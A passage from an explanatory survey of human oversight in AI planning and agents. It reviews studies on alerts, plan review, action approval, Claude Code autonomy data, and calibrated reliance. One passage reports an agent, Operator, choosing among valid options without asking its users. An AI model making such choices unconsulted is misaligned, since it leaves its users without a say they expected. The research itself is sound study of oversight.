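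RADAR raises an alert if the current situation makes a landmark unreachable. If the cause is a shortage, such as too few big engines, it suggests requesting more. It repeats the analysis whenever the plan or the situation changes. Since every possible plan must reach each landmark, a correctly calculated alert can be a false alarm only if the domain model is wrong, which makes it a good reason to interrupt someone.

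All seven people who assessed the system in a survey considered the alerts relevant, and one felt they interfered with using it. Four wanted an alert to stop the plan from going out, while three wanted only a warning. Blocking the plan would be risky if the chief knew something that the domain model left out, such as an engine on its way from the next town.

For a larger study, Grover and colleagues built a similar system called iPass, because students are easier to recruit than fire chiefs. Fifty-six students each planned two imaginary students' degree programmes, with 20 minutes for each. They used one of four versions:

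- **Neither feature:** the program reported only whether the finished plan was valid.
- **Validation:** it identified actions that couldn't go ahead and gave the reason, such as a missing prerequisite course.
- **Suggestions:** it completed an unfinished plan.
- **Both features.**

Students with both features finished significantly faster than students with neither. Neither feature alone made a significant difference, but with only 13 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Students asked for suggestions about four times on average, then deleted and replaced many of the suggested actions, probably because the planner didn't know their preferences. They rarely opened the explanations, averaging 0.14 times per person with suggestions alone and 0.91 with both features.

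The study provides little evidence about unrequested help, however, because students had to press a button to get validation or suggestions. Grover and colleagues also left out the landmark alerts, since the students had a handbook.

*The MMP* (Strenzke and Schulte, 2011) presents an assistant designed to stay silent unless the user, a helicopter commander who also directs three drones, appears to be making a mistake. One planner completes the commander's unfinished plan, while another plans the whole mission from scratch. The assistant can then compare the two plans' costs, and Strenzke and Schulte propose offering a new plan only if the gap exceeds a threshold after a set time, such as 20 seconds.

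The waiting time matters because the independent planner also needs time to find a good plan. In one example, the plan based on the commander's choices had become the better of the two after 16 seconds. An assistant that always recommended the independent planner's plan would have interrupted the commander to suggest a worse one. Comparing the two plans in this way was still mostly a proposal. In a trial with four army pilots, the assistant mainly suggested individual tasks, and the pilots rated these suggestions only slightly positively.

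### Reviewing, approving and monitoring

When an agent both writes and carries out a plan, the user can review the plan before the agent starts, approve each action, or watch and interrupt.

| | Reviewing the plan first | Approving each action | Monitoring and interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful against | Misunderstood goals | Single actions that could do serious harm | Problems that appear only during the work |
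| If errors are irreversible | Helps if the error is visible in the plan | Stops the action in time, if the user notices | Often too late |
| Attention required | One period of careful reading | A little, very often | Continuous, or frequent glances |
| Main weakness | Can't cover later surprises | Approval becomes a habit | The user may be looking elsewhere |

Gulati and colleagues' results support a review at the start, since a misunderstood goal can be easy to correct then and hard to correct later. But a plan is a prediction, so early approval may not be enough. A traveller who approves "book the cheapest direct flight" may still want a say if the only direct flight leaves at 5 am.

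The asking rule shows when individual approvals are worthwhile. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the user needs 15 seconds to review each one before approving it. If undoing a wrong action takes five minutes, reviewing all 100 takes 25 minutes and saves five on average, even if the user catches every error. But if a wrong action would destroy eight hours of work, each review saves almost five minutes on average when the user catches every error, and it is still worthwhile when the user catches only one in ten.

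*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division. Low-risk steps such as navigation may need only a record and a later check, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also advises designing agents to prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. This lowers $L$, which helps even when the user isn't paying attention.

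A planner has reason to consult the user when choosing between valid options, as well as before risky actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervise agents that operate websites, including sites with manipulative designs. One agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it frustrated participants by choosing between several valid options without asking. Supervising also required participants to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs.

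A user watching closely can still miss a choice that the agent never mentions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for programs that monitor agents for such choices and point the user to the evidence. These choices include assumptions about incomplete instructions.

Many users don't closely monitor agents as they work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They set limits before giving the agent a task, revised the plan with it, and reviewed the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 40.2% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% reported reviewing changes step by step.

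### What users of Claude Code do

The largest set of field data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users must approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

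| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. New users can refuse an action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and some may have changed a default setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who didn't give up on the agent, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

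Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic's article doesn't give the rate itself. Another analysis covered the reasons for stops and interruptions, with Claude classifying 500,000 of each. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
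|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

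The participants who used Operator had wanted to be offered a choice of approaches. In the largest group of interruptions, the user had information or a correction that the agent lacked, so a good question might have prevented many of them. Anthropic notes that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment, and its data don't show how often this happens.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and had Claude classify them from limited context. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent could identify these reliably and asked for approval only before taking them, it would make one request per 125 actions. People were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes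 reported human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic of approvals supports it for low-stakes, reversible actions. That doesn't mean monitoring works. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but the 91% of turns without one might contain no errors or many that nobody noticed.

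### Earned trust or inattention?

To apply the asking rule, a designer needs to know how often the planner is right and how often the user catches it when it is wrong. The record of users' corrections doesn't reveal either. Suppose a planner asks the dispatcher to confirm every plan, and the dispatcher corrects 5% of them. If the dispatcher never overrules a correct plan, this rate equals $q(1-p)$, which fits very different situations:

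| Planner is right ($p$) | User catches errors ($q$) | Plans corrected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% |

If each error wastes 30 minutes, asking saves 1.5 minutes per plan in every row, so under the rule a planner whose questions each take 2 minutes should stop asking. That is sensible in the first row. In the last row, the planner is wrong half the time and the dispatcher approves almost everything. Stopping the questions would save time there too, but the planner would still need repair, or the dispatcher would need a better way to check its plans.

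The planner's own confidence could provide an estimate of $p$, but Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy of this confidence varies between subjects. The value of $q$ is harder to estimate and can fall over time. This may have happened when people correcting AMBIPOM's plans began to accept answers that merely looked plausible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skimp on or skip reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

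How busy or confident users are is also a poor guide to whether they will catch a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

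A company could estimate $q$ by planting known errors, as researchers do in laboratory studies of reliance. If users caught half the planted errors and corrected 5% of ordinary plans, the planner would be wrong about 10% of the time. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The company could instead have experts recheck a random sample of accepted plans. Rechecking is practical for software, which people can run and test, but in fields such as medicine or law it may take as much expertise as writing the plan.

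One result from Anthropic suggests that users intervene less because the agent has earned their trust. Between August and December 2025, its staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone wouldn't explain the higher success rate. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both the user and Claude missed would have counted as a success.

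## Do people and planners do better together, and is their trust well placed?

A user who catches some of the planner's errors may also overrule it when it is right, so the two together can do worse than one of them alone. Whether joint planning seems worthwhile depends on what researchers compare it with.

### Better than whom?

Suppose a dispatcher and an automated planner separately plan the deliveries for the same 100 days. The dispatcher produces a good plan on 60 days and the planner on 80. When they work together, they produce a good plan on 70.

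| Comparison | Good plans | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the dispatcher alone | 70 against 60 | Better |
| Pair against the planner alone | 70 against 80 | Worse |
| Pair against the better of the two | 70 against 80 | Worse |

A study that made only the comparison in the top row would correctly report that the planner helps the dispatcher. But the company would get more good plans by using the planner alone.

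The person can also be the better planner. In most of the problems that Kim and colleagues set, people's advice improved the automated planner's plans on average, but the plans those people made themselves were better still.

The invented scores also show how hard it is to beat the stronger partner. Suppose both have a good plan on 50 of the days, only the planner has one on 30, only the dispatcher has one on 10, and neither has one on the remaining 10. Always following the planner gives 80 good plans. Tossing a coin whenever only one plan is good gives 70 on average. To beat the planner by choosing between the two plans, the pair has to pick the good one on more than 30 of the 40 days when only one is good. Perfect choices would give 90, and the pair could exceed that only by building plans that neither would have found alone.

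### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well the two did together. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

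On average, the pair did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, *g* was +0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

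It mattered even more who was better alone. The pair beat both partners when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

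In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to follow the AI. This fits the table, although they didn't test it directly.

Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher alone is slightly too strict when the two perform about equally well, because the higher score may be partly luck. This bias is too small to explain the loss in experiments where the AI was clearly stronger.

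Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). But only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

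In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways. These results are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments than for advising designers.

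### Does this apply to planning?

The average loss is most relevant when a planner proposes a finished plan and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is then deciding something the program has already decided, like the person judging a hotel review.

Building a plan together is different because it involves creating something, and the 2005 definition of mixed-initiative planning requires the person and the program to contribute different things. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the program separate parts of the task in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with just four effect sizes this could easily be chance.

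The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that the AI or the person couldn't do alone. Many planning problems are like this, because the planner can't start until somebody supplies the goals. A dispatcher who knows about the Thursday street market, when the planner doesn't, should also find it easier to tell when the planner is wrong. The meta-analyses therefore give good reason to doubt that adding a person always improves a plan, but they are unreliable for estimating how much joint planning improves or worsens the results.

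In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning mode. In planning mode, the agent asked questions and then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user could edit or run in part. People made fewer corrections afterwards and rated this mode more highly, but their finished spreadsheets were about as good without it. Both versions combined a person with an agent, so the study didn't test whether either combination beats the agent alone.

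### When users edit an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* includes the agent working alone as a comparison. Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan for each errand and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

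The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group only watched, another could edit the plan, another could correct each action during execution, and the last could do both. The table gives the share of errands that ended with the right result:

| Errand | Agent alone | User edits the plan | User corrects actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
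| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Overall, involving the user made no significant difference, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them unless the user split the step, which few did. The alarm plan needed no changes, and editing it made the results worse. For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could correct its actions sometimes caught the mistake.

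Users who took part also found the work more demanding and felt less confident. They had little incentive to make the effort, since the bonus was five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

Users probably have less reason to edit every plan now, because a current model would write far fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaving fewer errors to correct and more good plans that edits could spoil. Whether users should check execution depends on how reliably an agent follows its plan. In this study, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 attempts that started from a top-rated plan. Experienced developers often treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), but with the agent in the experiment they would have been wrong about a third of the time.

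### Did people trust the wrong plans?

For each errand, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. An answer counted as well-placed trust if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one.

Among people who only watched the agent, 51% of answers met this standard. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored 50%, because half the plans were correct. These participants trusted about 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust barely depended on a plan's quality. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate.

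However, the researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the plan, which weakens the measure. The credit card plan was flawed, yet the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was often reasonable. The plan for the Japan trip had the top rating, so people who trusted it counted as well calibrated, even though the agent working alone failed 94% of the time.

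The currency plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. About 89% of the people who only watched trusted it, even though it never worked. One participant said they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

### Appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Dispatchers may trust a planner and still redo its plans because they fear being blamed, or doubt it but accept its plans because the van has to leave. Appropriate reliance means accepting the planner's proposals when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting wrong proposals is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

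Measuring it takes two rates, because a single score can be misleading. Suppose a planner gets 80 of 100 plans right, and two dispatchers review them:

| | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher who accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Dispatcher who checks | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |

Both dispatchers make the right decision 80% of the time. But if a wrong plan wastes 30 minutes and replacing a rejected plan takes 5, the first loses 600 minutes and the second 360. If wrong plans wasted less time or replacements took longer, accepting every plan could be the better policy.

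These rates still don't show whether the planner changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers can record each person's own choice before showing them the planner's proposal. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this with estimates from data. Asking people afterwards how carefully they checked is less reliable. In a preliminary study with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me*, users accepted plausible work without checking it thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect.

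A program can also prompt users to think before they accept a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A control group got no prompts.

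Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions gave no further benefit and may have been worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so popularity may be a poor guide to choosing safeguards.

The same approach could help in the delivery problem. A plan that sends the van to the bookshop on a Thursday looks fine unless the dispatcher thinks about the road. Asking "What does this plan assume about the roads?" might remind the dispatcher of the street market, while asking what would happen if the van visited the school last probably wouldn't.

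### Live warnings for people planning routes

Computers can also help people plan without proposing anything. In *When immediate interactive Feedback Boosts Optimization Problem Solving* (Kefalidou, 2017), postgraduate students drew delivery routes for several trucks, each with a weight limit, on maps with between 33 and 45 points. In one experiment, some students had to correct invalid solutions after finishing each problem, but this didn't bring their routes any closer to the best known ones.

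In the other experiment, students worked on paper or with one of two versions of a computer tool. The basic version warned them as soon as they broke a rule, such as overloading a truck. The full version also showed running totals of weight and distance and offered help grouping customers. Neither version searched for routes.

| | Full tool | Warnings only | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the best known | 9.3% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
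| Average time, two smaller problems | 7.7 min | 9.0 min | 9.1 min |
| Average time, two larger problems | 10.3 min | 11.8 min | 7.9 min |

Students found significantly shorter routes with either version of the tool than with paper, and the difference between the two versions could have been chance. The tool slowed students down only on the larger problems, and the overall difference in time wasn't significant. One explanation is that students with paper settled for the first acceptable answer on the harder maps.

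The experiment compared people who had a computer's help with people who didn't. Even with help, people would not have beaten a computer working alone, since the best known distances came from a tabu search. If only distance matters, the search is the better choice for the company. Kefalidou's result is more useful where people have to draw the routes themselves for other reasons, because it suggests that immediate warnings can help them draw better ones.

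The warnings may not deserve all the credit, though. The tool also replaced pencils with a mouse and coloured the routes automatically.

### What the interface leaves out

When a program computes the routes, the human planner may only have to choose among them. In *Implications of technological changes in vehicle routing interfaces for planners' constraint processing*, Cegarra, Gacias and Lopez (2012) studied how the display affects this choice. Their 12 participants had spent nine months at a small transport consultancy. They had to pick the cheapest of 30 computed plans for moving 4,550 tons of sand by truck, train and barge, subject to either a time limit or a ban on a congested road.

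One display showed the cost, number of vehicles and duration of one plan at a time. Another added a map of the routes. A third left out the map but plotted all 30 plans together.

People decided faster and with less effort when they didn't have the map. Plotting all the plans together saved more time. In every condition, at least three-quarters of the participants found the best plan, and Cegarra and colleagues detected no difference in success. They considered this inconclusive because they had calculated that they needed 52 participants to detect such differences reliably.

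It would be risky to conclude that planners don't need maps, because the computed plans already took the congestion into account and participants never had to catch an error in the computer's data. A dispatcher who sees the van's route might think of the street market, but has no reason to when shown only costs and times. Removing the map saves effort on ordinary days but may also remove the user's best chance of noticing an unusual problem.

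The paper also cites evidence that people can trust automation too little. In one study, experienced planners cared little for automatic route selection because they were confident they could find a suitable route themselves. In another, students stopped following a route adviser after it gave bad advice, though some began following it again when its accuracy improved.

### Problems with the evidence

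Kirkpatrick and colleagues complained in 2005 that researchers evaluated mixed-initiative systems in an ad hoc way. They listed seven problems:

- no precise terms for different kinds of system
- many goals, some of which overlap or conflict
- no clear measures of progress
- few ways to organise results from different studies
- hypotheses too vague for an experiment to refute
- no standard procedures for evaluation
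- too many variables to account for in one study.

Researchers have used measures as different as crossings in a drawing, kilometres, points for errands and ratings of helpfulness, so nobody can combine their results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues were still asking for shared tasks, standard measures and a common vocabulary for ways of working together. More studies now state hypotheses that can fail, which is an improvement; *Plan-Then-Execute*, for example, tested four and confirmed none.

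The experiments on planning have other faults that Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't list. One is the size of the samples. Four students guided the search on each task in the main HuGS experiment, and *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* drew its 13 participants from a single laboratory. For a comparison of two separate groups, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each as

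$$n \approx \frac{16}{g^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $g$. Detecting a difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and detecting one as small as the average loss in the 2024 meta-analysis requires about 300. With 13 to 15 students per group, the iPass study that grew out of RADAR could reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation.

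It is also difficult to compare guided and unguided search when they run for different lengths of time. The HuGS researchers compared ten minutes of guided search with up to 150 minutes of unguided search, and the comparison was informative because they reported several time limits. But no single time limit is fair. If both searches get ten minutes, the computer in the guided search may sit idle while the person thinks, and a computer left running overnight may still be cheaper than a person working for ten minutes. Studies should report how much time the person and the computer each used, so that readers can calculate the cost with their own prices.

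The most serious fault is scoring plans by an objective that researchers themselves say is incomplete. Kim and colleagues' experiment, HuGS and the studies of conflicting wishes all did this. Suppose the dispatcher chooses a round that takes five minutes longer in order to keep a promise to the bookseller. If the score counts only driving time, the plan scores worse. Such scores penalise people for using knowledge the planner lacks, even though that knowledge is the main reason for involving them.

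### A better experiment

A delivery company could run a fairer test on its ordinary work. Each morning, a random draw would decide how a dispatcher's round gets planned:

1. The dispatcher plans alone.
2. The planner works alone from the written orders.
3. The planner first interviews the dispatcher, then works alone.
4. The dispatcher and the planner build the plan together.

The first two arrangements provide the baselines for all three comparisons. The interview is meant to separate the effect of the dispatcher's knowledge from the effect of the dispatcher's continued involvement. If joint planning did no better than planning after an interview, the company could interview the dispatcher in the morning and leave the rest of the planning to the program. The researchers should commit to their prediction for this comparison and their main measure before they start.

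They would judge the plans by their results: late parcels, broken promises, complaints, driving time and the dispatcher's working time. Customers wouldn't know which arrangement had produced their delivery. The test should leave out medicine deliveries to avoid putting patients at risk.

Using the same dispatchers in every arrangement would also reduce the number needed. If dispatchers' average results when working alone had a correlation of 0.7 with their average results when working with the planner, about 55 dispatchers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two arrangements. Using different dispatchers for each arrangement would require nearly 180 per group.

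To measure reliance, the researchers could plant errors in some of the planner's proposals and, before the van left, correct any that the dispatcher missed. They would report how often dispatchers accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones in each week. The test should run for several months, since a dispatcher who checks every plan in the first week may be accepting them without checking by the tenth.
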